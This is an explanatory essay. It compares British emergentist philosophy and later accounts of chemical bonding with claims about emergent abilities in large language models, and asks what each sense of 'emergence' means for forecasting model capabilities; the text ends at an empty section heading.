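# British emergentism and emergent AI capabilities: what the history means for forecasting

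## What do philosophers and AI researchers mean by "emergent"?

A property or behaviour is emergent when a whole has it but its parts on their own do not. The British emergentists, a line of philosophers from John Stuart Mill in 1843 to C. D. Broad in 1925, held that some of these properties follow laws that nobody could derive from the laws of the parts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Emergent Properties*, their view began to lose favour soon after Broad wrote, as quantum chemistry and molecular biology blurred the boundaries between the sciences, and interest in emergence revived only in the 1970s, with the study of complex systems. Since 2022 AI researchers have used the same word for abilities that large AI models have and smaller ones lack. If those abilities were emergent in the British sense, developers could not work out from a model's parts what a larger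 model would be able to do.

The usual example of an emergent AI capability is addition. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI introduced GPT-3, a family of eight language models of different sizes, and tested them on questions such as "What is 556 plus 497?" Models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit sums right less than 1% of the time. The 13-billion model managed 8%, and the 175-billion model 80%. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, likened the resulting graph to a hockey stick. Researchers still argue about that graph. Many of them call the jump emergent, but what they are claiming beyond the percentages depends on which of several meanings they intend.

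### Some AI vocabulary

A large language model is a neural network that learns from huge amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Its parameters are the numbers inside the network that training adjusts. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOPs, used in training, which was roughly 3 × 10²³ for the largest GPT-3 model.

Developers track pretraining, the long first phase of training, by watching the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, averaged over the text. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69, and one that always gives it a probability of one in a hundred has a loss of 4.6.

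Loss falls with scale in a regular way, and a scaling law is a formula fitted to this decline. The simplest form is L = a·C^(−b), where L is the loss, C is the training compute, and a and b are constants estimated from existing models. On logarithmic axes this is a straight line. Such fits span more than seven orders of magnitude, as Wei, Tay and colleagues note in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), so a developer can train a few small models, extend the line, and predict the loss of a much bigger one fairly well.

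The line does not give the big model's score on a particular benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions with a rule for marking the answers. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to weather forecasting, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than the weather next Tuesday. Any one task is a tiny part of everything the model might write, so its skill at that task can jump while its average performance improves slowly.

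### Five things the word can mean

Someone who calls GPT-3's addition emergent might mean that the whole model has an ability its parts lack, that the ability appears abruptly with scale, that nobody predicted it, that nobody trained the model for it, or that nobody could deduce it from the parts. Writers often switch between these meanings, though it is easy to find examples that fit one and not another.

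The philosopher Mark Bedau calls a property nominally emergent when a whole has it but its parts can't. GPT-3's ability to add is emergent in this sense, because no single parameter can add. So is a pocket calculator's, because no single transistor can add, even though engineers planned the whole device. *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence* gives the example of a circle, which has a shape although its points have none. Anyone who knows that the points all lie at the same distance from a centre can derive the circle at once. Every ability of every model is nominally emergent, so the term doesn't distinguish GPT-3 from any other model.

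An ability can appear abruptly as a model grows and still be explainable. Most language models are transformers, networks that process text through a stack of layers. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer cannot solve at a given difficulty unless it has some minimum number of layers. Theorists can find the reason for this threshold in the model's architecture.

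A capability can also be surprising even when it improves gradually. Ganguli and colleagues tested language models as recommendation systems, a task for which the models had seen almost no explicit training data. To the researchers' surprise, the models could do it in a simple way, and larger models did it better, with no sudden jump.

GPT-3's results include an ability that nobody trained for and that still improves smoothly. In one test, the models had to unscramble words in which only the first two and last two letters were in place. The table compares the scores with those for addition, in per cent correct. Every prompt included some solved examples, a method called few-shot prompting, and nobody adjusted the parameters for the task.

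| Parameters | Two-digit addition | Three-digit addition | Anagrams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.7 billion | 11.9 | 0.9 | 18.9 |
| 13 billion | 55.5 | 8.4 | 25.6 |
| 175 billion | 100 | 80.4 | 39.7 |

Anagram scores rise with model size across all eight models. If the scores of the smallest model (125 million parameters) and the 13-billion-parameter model are plotted against the logarithm of size, a straight line through them predicts about 39% for the largest model, which scored 39.7%. The same crude method predicts about 13% for three-digit addition, but the largest model scored 80%. Both tests used the same family of models, so training was identical, yet the method failed only for addition.

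The phrase "not trained for" is imprecise. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) contrast language models with quartz, which turns pressure into voltage because of how its silicon and oxygen bond, although nothing designed or selected it to do so. A language model takes in an enormous amount of human knowledge from its training text, which includes sums. Nobody trained GPT-3 specifically in arithmetic, but it had examples to learn from.

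The last of the five claims is that nobody could deduce the ability from the parts. It is the only one that the British emergentists based their doctrine on, and the hardest to illustrate, because there may be very few true cases. The philosopher David Chalmers thinks consciousness is one. If he is right, conscious states would still accompany brain states in a regular way, so an observer who had learned the regularity could predict them, and they need not appear suddenly. Even a very steep accuracy curve is therefore no evidence of this kind of emergence.

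### Strong and weak emergence

The usual terms for this contrast are strong and weak emergence. Bedau had already contrasted them in *Weak Emergence* (1997), and Chalmers, who cites him, distinguished them by what can be deduced. In *Varieties of Emergence* (2002), Chalmers calls a high-level phenomenon strongly emergent when truths about it are "not deducible even in principle from truths in the low-level domain", and weakly emergent when those truths are "unexpected given the principles governing the low-level domain". A later version, *Strong and weak emergence* (2006), adds to both definitions that the phenomenon must arise from the low-level domain.

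Strongly emergent properties can still follow strict laws. Chalmers holds that the state of the brain fixes the state of consciousness, but only because nature contains an extra basic law connecting them. This law resembles Broad's trans-ordinal laws, which linked the structure of a whole to its new properties. Chalmers has two main reasons for thinking that no one could derive it from physics. A colour-blind scientist who knew every physical fact about brains still could not work out what seeing red is like, and a world physically identical to ours but without consciousness seems free of contradiction. He knows of no other clear case of strong emergence. He argues that an ideal reasoner who knew all the physical facts and all the facts about consciousness could deduce everything else, including the facts of chemistry and economics.

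The reasoner's starting information matters here. Given a complete record of where every atom is at every moment, the reasoner can easily read off the molecules. A reasoner who has only the laws of physics and a starting arrangement must work out that record first, and would fail if special laws applied whenever atoms formed certain configurations. Chalmers treats such a case as an intermediate but still radical kind of emergence. The only candidates he can offer come from some disputed interpretations of quantum measurement.

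Bedau is blunter about strong emergence. His 1997 paper calls it "uncomfortably like magic" and, worse, useless to science, noting that its defenders kept citing the same few papers, by then some twenty-five years old. (He is criticizing a version in which the whole has its own causal powers over the parts, which is somewhat different from Chalmers's idea.) Bedau thinks science needs a weaker notion. In a system S made of small parts, with a rule D for how the parts change from one moment to the next, a large-scale state P is weakly emergent if it "can be derived from D and S's external conditions but only by simulation". Since no formula gives the answer directly, one has to apply the rule step by step, and looking further ahead takes more work.

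His illustration is the Game of Life, John Conway's grid of cells that are either alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a live cell survives only with two or three live neighbours. Some patterns under this rule are easy. The glider, a group of five live cells, returns to its own shape every four steps, one square further along the diagonal. The R pentomino, which also starts from five cells, boils outward in every direction and throws off gliders as it goes. Will it grow for ever? As far as anyone knows, the only way to find out is to run it. (It settles down at step 1,103.)

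The two definitions of weak emergence classify these patterns differently. Gliders are Chalmers's own example, since nobody would expect them from the rule. On a strict reading of Bedau's test, the glider's path isn't weakly emergent, because multiplication alone gives its position a million steps from now. The R pentomino passes Bedau's test, even for a viewer who has watched it a hundred times and is no longer surprised. Surprise depends on the observer, and Chalmers called emergence "a psychological property" in a note he wrote as a student and attached to the 2002 paper. Bedau insists that his notion has nothing to do with human limits, and that even an ideal calculator would have to go through the steps. For Chalmers, a strongly emergent phenomenon will usually be weakly emergent too, whereas for Bedau nothing can be both.

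According to *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, Jessica Wilson objects that Bedau's definition still depends on psychology, because a definition based on what can't be derived describes our knowledge and not the world. This dispute matters less for forecasting than for metaphysics, because a forecaster's problem is one of knowledge anyway. A definition broad enough for both camps would call a property weakly emergent if it follows in principle from the parts and their interactions but is unexpected or requires a simulation to derive.

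### The definition in AI research

Wei and colleagues, most of them at Google, wrote the standard definition in AI, which calls an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger ...". They took the general idea that enough change in quantity can bring a change in kind from the physicist Philip Anderson's 1972 essay "More Is Different". Under their definition, performance must also stay near chance up to some threshold of scale and then rise well above chance, and the rise must not be predictable by extending the trend from smaller models.

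So the AI definition combines abruptness with failed prediction. Wei and colleagues also remark that developers do not explicitly include such tasks in pretraining. The definition does not depend on whether anyone could deduce the ability from the parts.

This definition is also weaker than the word "emergent" suggests. An ability counts as present if the model does better than chance. Wei and colleagues say three-digit arithmetic emerges in the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3, which got more than nine in ten additions wrong. An ability counts as unpredicted if extrapolating from smaller models would not have predicted it, even if another method could. The threshold is not fixed either, because, as they point out, better training data may let a smaller model acquire the ability.

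The wording spread quickly. *Emergence* (2025), a survey of the idea across the sciences, counts more than 5,500 citations within four years, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still uses it to introduce the subject, while noting that other researchers dispute the suddenness. Krakauer and colleagues think this usage is mistaken. They argue that in the study of complex systems, emergence means that a new and much shorter description of a system becomes available and predicts its behaviour well. Fluid dynamics, for example, needs pressure and total mass but not the details of individual molecules. Emergence in this sense doesn't require a sudden jump. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) agree in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, writing that an abrupt curve is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for emergence in Anderson's sense.

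This complaint is fair, and it moves the question from test scores to what goes on inside the network. But it does not bring AI closer to the British doctrine, because nobody doubts that the pressure of a gas follows from its molecules.

### What the difference means for a forecaster

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its next model will be able to help someone attack a power grid. The abilities that surprised forecasters in the past may have been emergent only in Chalmers's weak sense. Forecasters may have missed them because they looked at an unhelpful score, had no model between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, or lacked a theory of what the task demands. These problems can be fixed, so later forecasters could routinely predict abilities that were emergent for earlier ones.

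Bedau's version is less encouraging for forecasting. The ability can be derived in principle, with no mystery involved, but if the only way to derive it is to carry out the process, that may mean training the model. The derivation would then be finished only when the ability already existed, too late to serve as a warning.

Strong emergence would be even worse for forecasters. Even someone with complete knowledge of a model's parameters, training text and training procedure could not predict the ability before it first appeared. Afterwards, a forecaster could record which structures produce the ability and apply that rule to later models. But if a capability is dangerous, its first appearance is the one people most need to predict. The British emergentists believed that chemists, similarly, could not predict the properties of a new compound before it was first made.

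## What did the British emergentists claim about chemistry and life?

In *Of the Composition of Causes*, a chapter of his *System of Logic* (1843), Mill distinguished two ways causes can act together. In one, which he called mechanical, the joint effect is the sum of the separate effects. If one force drives a body north and another drives it east, the body ends up exactly where it would have been if the forces had acted one after the other. This is true even when the effects cancel out. A stream and a drain may leave the level of a reservoir unchanged, although each still moves as much water as it would on its own.

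He called the other way chemical, because in chemistry the combined effect is not the sum of the separate effects. Water shows no trace of the properties of hydrogen or oxygen, and sugar of lead does not taste like acetic acid and lead put together. He called the laws of such combinations heteropathic. Someone who knows the laws of mechanics can calculate the effect of an untried combination, but a chemist has to try it, "at least in the present state of our knowledge". Mill did not add this qualification when he wrote about living things. The tongue consists of gelatine, fibrin and similar substances, but he thought that no amount of knowledge about these substances would let anyone infer that a tongue can taste.

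Mill still hoped that chemists would learn to predict new compounds. They already had a few rules, such as Claude Berthollet's finding that two dissolved salts exchange their components whenever the exchange can produce an insoluble compound. A chemist who knows this rule can predict what some mixtures will do without mixing them. Mill thought that with enough rules of this kind, chemistry might become a deductive science. Physiology might too, by working out the complicated facts from a few simple laws of life, although he thought nobody would ever derive those laws from the ingredients of living bodies.

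In the same chapter, Mill comes close to the modern idea of a threshold. In his example, a certain amount of heat makes a body expand, twice as much melts it, and three times as much decomposes it. These effects differ in kind, so they can't be proportional to the heat. Mill concluded that effects stop being proportional to their causes at exactly the points where new laws take over. The later emergentists did not rely on abrupt changes.

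In *Resultants and Emergents* (1875), George Henry Lewes called an effect a resultant if it is the sum or difference of the forces that produce it. His example was a planet's orbit, which combines the planet's motion along a tangent with its motion towards the sun. He introduced the word "emergent" for the effects that Mill had called heteropathic.

### Alexander and Lloyd Morgan

The philosopher Samuel Alexander made emergence part of a metaphysical system in *Space, Time, and Deity* (1920). In his view, everything that happens is a physical and chemical process, but some processes are complex enough to take on a new quality, such as life or mind, and to follow special laws. He thought the emergence of a new quality could not be explained, and wrote that the investigator must accept it with "natural piety", a phrase he borrowed from Wordsworth.

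It is unclear whether Alexander thought that these qualities bring new forces. Elly Vintiadis, in the survey article *Emergence*, treats him as the one British emergentist who did not believe that higher levels act on lower ones. Alexander held that a mental process is a neural process, and that an ideal calculator who knew only the lower-level laws could predict every physical process in a brain and would miss only its mental quality. The Stanford entry *Emergent Properties* suggests that his position may have been close to what philosophers now call weak emergence.

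But Alexander insisted that a neural process without its mental quality would not have the same effects. Brian McLaughlin, the philosopher who gave the British emergentists their name, takes him to mean that complex structures behave in ways that do not follow from lower-level laws, though he finds Alexander's texts hard to reconcile. The ideal calculator is a problem for this reading, because if brains obeyed special laws of motion, a calculator who didn't know them would get some of the motions wrong.

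In the opening lecture of *Emergent Evolution* (1923), the biologist C. Lloyd Morgan used the example of carbon bisulphide, a compound of carbon and sulphur. He called its weight a resultant, meaning that it is the sum of the weights of its components, and a chemist could have predicted it before the first molecule formed. He called some of its other properties emergents and thought nobody could have predicted them in advance, though chemists who have seen one case can predict the next. Morgan applied the idea to evolution, in which he thought life, mind and reflective thought had each appeared as something new. As Vintiadis explains, he believed that these new things change the course of events at the levels below them.

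### Broad's definition

In *Mechanism and Its Alternatives*, Broad (1925) stated the emergentist doctrine more exactly than anyone before him. He left it to scientists to find out whether anything in nature is emergent, and saw his own job as saying what they should look for.

Take a whole whose parts A, B and C stand in some relation R, and write it R(A, B, C). For its characteristic properties to be emergent, four things must be true:

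- There are wholes that consist of A, B and C in the relation R.
- Every whole with parts of those kinds, in that kind of relation, has the properties.
- A, B and C can also occur in wholes where the relation is of a different kind.
- Nobody could deduce the properties, even in theory, from the most complete knowledge of A, B and C "in isolation or in other wholes" that are not of the form R(A, B, C).

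A mechanist, Broad's name for his opponent, accepts everything on the list except the last item. Both sides therefore agree that the parts and their arrangement completely determine the properties of the whole, so two samples with the same atoms in the same arrangement will never differ. They disagree about whether someone could work out those properties without having seen a sample.

The words "or in other wholes" make emergence much harder to establish. The properties of silver chloride are emergent only if a chemist could not predict them even after examining pure silver, pure chlorine and every other compound of either element, and looking for patterns.

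### Two taps, a clock and silver chloride

According to Broad, nobody ever predicts how a whole will behave from its parts and their arrangement alone. He gives the example of two taps above a tank, one of which delivers 3 litres a minute by itself and the other 2. It doesn't follow logically that they will deliver 5 together. If both draw on the same pipe, each may run more slowly when the other is open. If one runs hot and the other cold, the volume will change when the water mixes, even if each tap delivers as much as it did before.

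Combining forces also requires a rule. Velocities of 3 and 4 miles an hour at right angles combine to give a velocity of 5 miles an hour, because √(3² + 4²) = 5. Physicists found this rule by experiment, not by thinking about each force separately.

Predicting how a whole will behave therefore requires knowing how its parts behave separately and how those behaviours combine. Broad calls the rule for combining them, the law of composition, a "suppressed premise". People know it so well that they tend to overlook it. They learned it from other wholes and assume it will hold for the new one.

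Broad's test for emergence therefore differs from the one Mill and Lewes used, since many effects that are not additive can still be deduced. The volume of the mixed water is not the sum of the two volumes, so it would count as emergent by Mill and Lewes's standard. By Broad's standard it is an ordinary mechanical effect, because anyone who knows how the volume of water varies with temperature can deduce it.

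A clock is his example of a whole that a mechanist can explain. Someone who has never seen a clock can predict exactly what it will do if they know how it is put together and have learned from other objects how springs and rigid bodies behave. The prediction is safe because the laws of composition in mechanics have held for wholes of very different sizes, materials and structures.

Broad knew of no general law that gave the properties of silver chloride, or any other compound, from its elements and structure. Chemists also didn't have a law for all silver compounds and another for all chlorine compounds that they could combine to predict the properties of silver chloride. They had learned those properties by studying samples of silver chloride, and they could apply what they learned only to other samples. Broad therefore called the law connecting the compound with its elements "unique and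 ultimate".

He thought chemists could know some things in advance about new compounds. Organic chemists had found that a certain grouping of carbon, oxygen and hydrogen atoms makes a compound acidic, so they could reasonably expect the next compound with that grouping to be an acid. They found such rules by changing one thing at a time, for instance replacing chlorine with bromine or iodine while keeping the structure fixed. Similar rules had made Mill hopeful. But each rule covers only some properties of some compounds, chemists had to discover it from the compounds themselves, and nobody could show that all the rules were special cases of a single law.

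Broad writes "so far as we know" three times in his paragraph on silver chloride. He admits that he can't give a conclusive example of emergence, because people disagree about whether anything is emergent. He thinks it very probable that all atoms consist of positive and negative particles in different numbers and arrangements. If those particles follow the same laws of force and composition in every whole, however complicated, then chemistry is mechanistic and silver chloride was never emergent. His definition of emergence would still stand, because it only describes what emergence would be, whereas his claim about silver chloride relied on the chemistry of 1925.

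### The archangel and the smell of ammonia

Broad explains what he means by "even in theory" by imagining a "mathematical archangel" in place of the physicist Ernest Rutherford. The archangel can do any calculation and can see the structure of atoms as easily as people see haystacks. If a mechanistic theory of chemistry is true, the archangel can deduce how silver chloride behaves without ever observing a sample, but if the emergent theory is true, it has to observe one.

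By this standard, a property isn't emergent just because deducing it would take a thousand years or require details too small for any microscope to show. The archangel could work out what the R pentomino does by running it, so Bedau's weak emergence is compatible with what Broad called mechanism.

Broad then supposes that mechanism is true and argues that the archangel could deduce nearly everything in the textbook about ammonia, but not its smell. The archangel could deduce that nitrogen and hydrogen combine when an electric discharge passes through them, that the compound has three atoms of hydrogen to one of nitrogen, and that it is a gas that dissolves easily in water. From the structure of the molecule, the archangel could also predict changes in the lining of the nose and in the olfactory nerves, but not that these changes come with a smell, let alone the particular smell of ammonia.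 To know that, the archangel would have to smell ammonia or hear about it from someone who had.

Broad treats smells and colours as special because we can't form an idea of them without experiencing them. We can describe a motion nobody has ever seen by giving its direction and speed, but we can't form the idea of sky-blue just by thinking about colour in general. He concludes that the laws connecting the movements of particles with colours and smells, which he calls trans-physical laws, must be emergent however far physics advances. Vintiadis sees this as a forerunner of the argument about the colour-blind scientist, which Chalmers uses to make a similar point about consciousness.

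Broad does not rule out a mechanistic chemistry or biology, provided that it deals only with behaviour that can be described completely by the position, size, shape and arrangement of parts. Reacting, dissolving, breathing and growing might all turn out to be deducible. A discovery could therefore overturn his much more tentative view that compounds and organisms are emergent, but no discovery in chemistry could overturn his argument that smells are. For example, refuting him on silver chloride would not affect his argument about the smell of ammonia.

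### Life without a vital substance

Broad thought of a living body as a compound of compounds. A physiologist may not be able to learn how a living body behaves by studying the chemicals in it, just as a chemist may not be able to learn about silver chloride by studying silver and chlorine separately. He imagined nature as a series of levels, or "orders", in which the things at each level consist of things from the level below. Under a trans-ordinal law, things of a lower order, in certain proportions and arrangements, make up a whole with new properties that nobody could have deduced. An intra-ordinal law connects properties at the same level.

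Broad's example of a possible trans-ordinal law is that every body made of certain chemicals in a certain arrangement can reproduce. Some facts about organisms don't need such a law. Broad suspected that many facts about the beating of the heart follow from ordinary physics and chemistry together with the structure of the body, and an animal's mass obeys the same laws as a stone's. He also found nothing mysterious in trans-ordinal laws. Scientists can use them to predict and control things, as they would any other law. The only difference is that scientists have to wait for an actual example before they can discover the law.

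Many of his contemporaries thought there were only two possible theories of life. Broad described three:

| Theory | Why living things behave differently | Could the archangel predict it from non-living matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial vitalism | They contain a special component, often called an entelechy | No |
| Emergent vitalism | Their ordinary chemical parts are arranged in a special way, and a new law applies to that arrangement | No |
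| Biological mechanism | Their ordinary chemical parts are arranged in a special way, and the old laws still suffice | Yes |

The biologist Hans Driesch was the best-known defender of entelechies. Broad grants that explaining behaviour by a hidden component is respectable in chemistry, where people inferred that some elements existed long before anyone isolated them. But chemists had isolated many other elements, and nobody had isolated an entelechy. Chemists can also move a group of atoms from one compound to another and watch the properties change, whereas nobody can move an entelechy from a living man into a corpse and see the corpse revive. Defenders might reply that an entelechy by nature cannot be perceived. Broad compares this to the claim that spirits appear only in the dark and before a sympathetic audience, which "may well be true but is certainly very unfortunate".

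Despite its name, emergent vitalism agrees with biological mechanism that organisms are made only of matter. The two views disagree only about the laws that organisms follow. Broad thought people had accepted entelechies mainly because they found mechanism unconvincing and didn't realise they had another choice.

Broad's own reason for preferring emergent vitalism to mechanism is weaker. He argues that every machine whose history we know goes back to a designer. A mechanist who says that organisms are machines should therefore conclude that somebody designed the first ones, while an emergentist can suppose that matter has a natural tendency to form organisms. But once something reproduces, natural selection can produce structures that look designed, so the argument applies at most to the first organisms. Broad also admits that the supposed tendency is vague and that scientists would have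 to work out the details, and he calls his decision tentative.

### New forces

McLaughlin argues that, for chemistry and life, the doctrine's claim about what people can and cannot deduce also implies something about how matter moves. Atoms move when they rearrange themselves in a chemical reaction. If nobody could deduce that rearrangement from the forces between particles, even with unlimited powers of calculation, some other force must also be moving the atoms.

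McLaughlin calls this a configurational force. It is a fundamental force that only certain arrangements of particles exert, and that no pair of particles could exert. In symbols, the total force on particle *i* would be

F*ᵢ* = Σ*ⱼ* f*ᵢⱼ* + g*ᵢ*

where f*ᵢⱼ* is the force that particle *j* exerts on it, and g*ᵢ* is the configurational force. When the particle is on its own or in the wrong sort of structure, g*ᵢ* is zero, so experiments on isolated particles would never reveal it. The archangel would get the motion wrong for the same reason. The weak attractions between molecules known as van der Waals forces don't qualify, because they come from the electrical forces between the particles inside the molecules.

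This is the intermediate case that Chalmers described, in which special laws apply whenever atoms form certain configurations. Such laws can be consistent with classical physics. Newton's second law, F = ma, relates the total force on a body to its acceleration but does not specify which forces exist. A configurational force could add to the others and have an equal and opposite reaction. Energy could also be conserved if particles stored potential energy that only the right arrangement could release. The Scottish philosopher Alexander Bain, an ally of Mill's, made much the same point about energy in 1870. Some chemists also took special chemical forces seriously. In 1909 Walther Nernst wrote that explaining chemical bonds would probably require a natural force other than the electrical ones, something like gravity.

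"Configurational forces" is McLaughlin's term, and the emergentists were wary of talking about forces. Morgan thought the word was ambiguous and worried that it suggested a special agent at work, while Broad wrote about laws and deductions. Still, McLaughlin's reading fits Broad's view of silver chloride, where the behavior of atoms needs explaining. It doesn't apply to the smell of ammonia, because a smell could accompany events in the nose without moving any atoms. It also fits Alexander badly if he really believed that a calculator with only the lower-level laws could predict every physical process.

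It also makes the doctrine testable, as its defenders wanted. According to Vintiadis, they thought that only empirical evidence could show whether a property is emergent. A physicist would have to calculate how atoms should move under the forces between pairs of particles and compare the result with a real reaction. A persistent difference would be evidence for a configurational force, and repeated close agreement would be evidence against one. When Broad published his book in 1925, he knew of no workable electron-based account of chemical bonds from which to start the calculation.

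## How were chemical bonding and living processes later explained from their parts?

Physicists already had an electron-based account of the elements, but it did not extend to bonds. In his Nobel Prize lecture, *The structure of the atom* (1922), Niels Bohr explained the periodic table by imagining how a nucleus captures its electrons one at a time. The first two electrons go into the first group of orbits and the next eight into the second, which is full at neon, the tenth element. The eleventh electron, in sodium, starts a third group. Chemical behaviour depends especially on the outer electrons, so similar behaviour recurs whenever they have a similar arrangement. Lithium, sodium and potassium, for example, are all soft metals that react with water, and each has one loosely held outer electron.

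Bohr could also explain the rare earths, metals so alike that chemists struggled to separate them. In these atoms the added electrons go into an inner group and leave the outer electrons almost unchanged. His theory required the series to end at element 71, so element 72, which nobody had isolated, should resemble zirconium. The French physicist Alexandre Dauvillier then reported faint X-ray lines of element 72 in a sample of rare earths. According to the historian Finn Aaserud, Bohr was at first inclined to accept this result. But his colleagues George Hevesy and Dirk Coster looked for the element in zirconium minerals, found it there, and named it hafnium.

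The prediction was correct, but a chemist could have made it without Bohr. Julius Thomsen had put the missing element next to zirconium in his periodic table, based on the kind of chemical resemblances that Broad allowed. Bohr had also relied on observed spectra to work out where the electrons go. He called his theory "very preliminary", and it did not explain why two hydrogen atoms bond.

### The hydrogen molecule

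The American chemist G. N. Lewis proposed in 1916 that a bond is a pair of electrons shared between two nuclei. Esposito and Naddeo (2013) point out in *The Genesis of the Quantum Theory of the Chemical Bond* that Lewis could not say what force held the atoms together. Opposite charges explain why a sodium ion attracts a chloride ion, but not why two hydrogen atoms bond, since both are neutral. The philosopher Robin Hendry writes in *Prospects for Strong Emergence in Chemistry* that Lewis even asked whether the law of electrical attraction might need revising at short distances.

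In 1927, the physicists Walter Heitler and Fritz London explained the bond in the hydrogen molecule from its parts. *Between Accuracy and Manageability* (Park 2009) follows their calculation step by step. They started with the basic equation of quantum mechanics (Schrödinger's equation), the electrical forces among two electrons and two nuclei, and the known solution for a single hydrogen atom. They used no measurements of hydrogen molecules.

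The solution for an atom is a wave function, whose square gives the probability of finding the electron at each point. Call it ψ for an atom around the first nucleus and φ for an atom around the second. When the atoms are far apart, ψ(1)φ(2) describes them well, with electron 1 at the first nucleus and electron 2 at the second. But electrons are indistinguishable, so φ(1)ψ(2) is just as good a description. Heitler and London therefore combined the two, in the only two ways that treat the electrons alike:

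Ψ₊ = [ψ(1)φ(2) + φ(1)ψ(2)] / √(2 + 2S)

Ψ₋ = [ψ(1)φ(2) − φ(1)ψ(2)] / √(2 − 2S)

S measures how far the two atoms overlap. Compared with two separate atoms, the energies are

E₊ = (J + K) / (1 + S) and E₋ = (J − K) / (1 − S)

J is the electrical energy the atoms would have if each electron stayed with its own nucleus. K, the exchange term, arises because both assignments of the electrons are present at once. At the distances that matter, K is negative and much larger in magnitude than J. E₊ therefore falls below zero as the atoms approach, and they bind, but it rises again if they get too close. E₋ is positive at every distance, so atoms in that state repel each other. Quantum mechanics allows the binding state only when the two electrons have opposite spins, which explains why Lewis's electrons come in pairs.

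The usual explanation for the lower energy is that the two terms in Ψ₊ reinforce each other between the nuclei, so more of the electrons' charge sits where both nuclei attract it. In Ψ₋ the terms cancel there. This explanation leaves out the electrons' kinetic energy, which rises when they have less room. *Impact of the Heitler–London hydrogen molecule paper on chemistry*, a review for the paper's fiftieth anniversary, concludes that the charge gathers in the middle because this reduces the kinetic energy while raising the electrical energy as little as possible. Chemists still disagree about the best physical picture. *The Physical Origin of Covalent Bonding* (2014) traces the difficulty to quantum mechanics itself, where, unlike in classical mechanics, a successful calculation doesn't come with an obvious physical interpretation.

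Heitler and London estimated K only roughly. Their curve had its lowest point with the nuclei 0.8 ångströms apart (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre) and gave a binding energy of about 2.4 electronvolts. They did not print a comparison with the measured values, which are 0.74 ångströms and 4.725 electronvolts. Their calculation accounted for about half the strength of the bond.

Others soon improved on the figure. Yoshikatsu Sugiura calculated K properly, and Shou Chin Wang let the electron clouds shrink around the nuclei. Rosen let each cloud bulge towards the other atom, and Sidney Weinbaum allowed for moments when both electrons are at the same nucleus. Hubert James and Albert Coolidge dropped the idea of two separate atoms and used a flexible formula that included the distance between the electrons, adding terms until the answer stopped changing much.

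| Calculation | Binding energy (electronvolts) | Share of measured value |
|---|---|---|
| Heitler and London, 1927 | 2.4 | 51% |
| Sugiura, 1927 | 3.14 | 66% |
| Wang, 1928 | 3.76 | 80% |
| Rosen, 1931 | 4.02 | 85% |
| Weinbaum, 1933 | 4.10 | 87% |
| James and Coolidge, 1933 (13 terms) | 4.697 | 99.4% |
| Measured | 4.725 | 100% |

(Papers of the time often give a measured value nearer 4.4. That is the energy it takes to break up a real molecule, which is always vibrating a little.)

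The mathematics prevented these physicists from simply adjusting their formulas until they got the right answer. Any approximate wave function gives an energy at or above the true lowest energy, so the calculated bond can be too weak but never too strong. A physicist can therefore tell that a change that lowers the energy is an improvement without looking at the measured value.

The result limits the configurational forces that McLaughlin attributes to the emergentists. If a further force acted only on atoms arranged as a molecule, its effect on the binding energy would have to fit into a gap of 0.03 electronvolts. Physicists often spoke of "exchange forces", but the formulas for J and K contain only electrical attractions and repulsions between pairs of particles. The rule for combining the parts was new, but physicists had learned and tested it on single atoms, including helium, where Egil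 Hylleraas's calculation came within 0.0016 electronvolts of the measured energy. Broad allowed mechanists to learn such rules from other wholes, so the bond that Heitler and London explained is mechanical by his standard.

### Known laws, unsolvable equations

In 1929 the physicist Paul Dirac wrote that the laws needed for the whole of chemistry were completely known, and the only difficulty was that they led to "equations much too complicated to be soluble". Lennard-Jones (1929) noted that theorists had so far worked out only one case of bonding quantitatively, the hydrogen molecule. Dirac was therefore extrapolating from a two-electron molecule to all of chemistry.

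Dirac's remark separates two easily confused questions: whether a compound's behaviour follows from the laws of its particles, and whether anyone can carry out the derivation. Broad's archangel would have no difficulty with the calculation, but chemists did. If the nuclei are held fixed, the wave function of a molecule with N electrons depends on 3N coordinates. A table of the wave function with only ten values for each coordinate would need a million entries for a hydrogen molecule, which has two electrons, and 10³⁰ for a water molecule, which has ten.

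Theorists found ways to avoid such tables, but progress was slow. According to Park, even by the early 1960s nobody had applied Hylleraas's method to an atom with more than three electrons. James tried the chlorine molecule and gave up. He then turned to the six-electron lithium molecule and found that earlier calculations, which ignored the inner electrons, had matched experiment by luck. When he included those electrons, the agreement disappeared. He concluded that his method would work in principle for any two-atom molecule, but that "the limits of human patience" restricted its use.

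Electronic computers revived the field after the Second World War. According to Hendry's *The Physicists, the Chemists and the Pragmatics of Explanation*, the chemist Charles Coulson put the practical limit for accurate calculations at about 20 electrons in 1960. A single unit of silver chloride, Broad's main example, has 64. So 35 years after Broad wrote, nobody could have calculated its properties that accurately, although few physicists doubted that these properties followed from known laws.

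Meanwhile, chemists used rougher models and put known chemical facts into them. Coulson thought these often explained more than the exact calculations did. Correctly calculating that the bond between hydrogen and fluorine is stronger than the one between two fluorine atoms does little to explain why the first is so strong and the second so weak. Some of the rough models also led to new predictions. The Woodward–Hoffmann rules, which chemists use to predict the products of certain reactions, came from models that treat parts of the molecule as if quantum mechanics did not apply to them.

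The gap has since narrowed but not closed. *The Physical Origin of Covalent Bonding* reports that wave mechanics yields the bonds in every molecule for which anyone has done an accurate enough calculation. But the philosopher of chemistry Eric Scerri argued in 2012 that theories of bonding still did not let chemists predict a compound's properties from those of its components, except in the simplest cases. According to Manafu's summary in *A Novel Approach to Emergence in Chemistry* (2015), Scerri holds that this failure could be due to the limits of current theories, and that it is an open question whether it reflects a deeper kind of emergence.

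### One equation for two molecules

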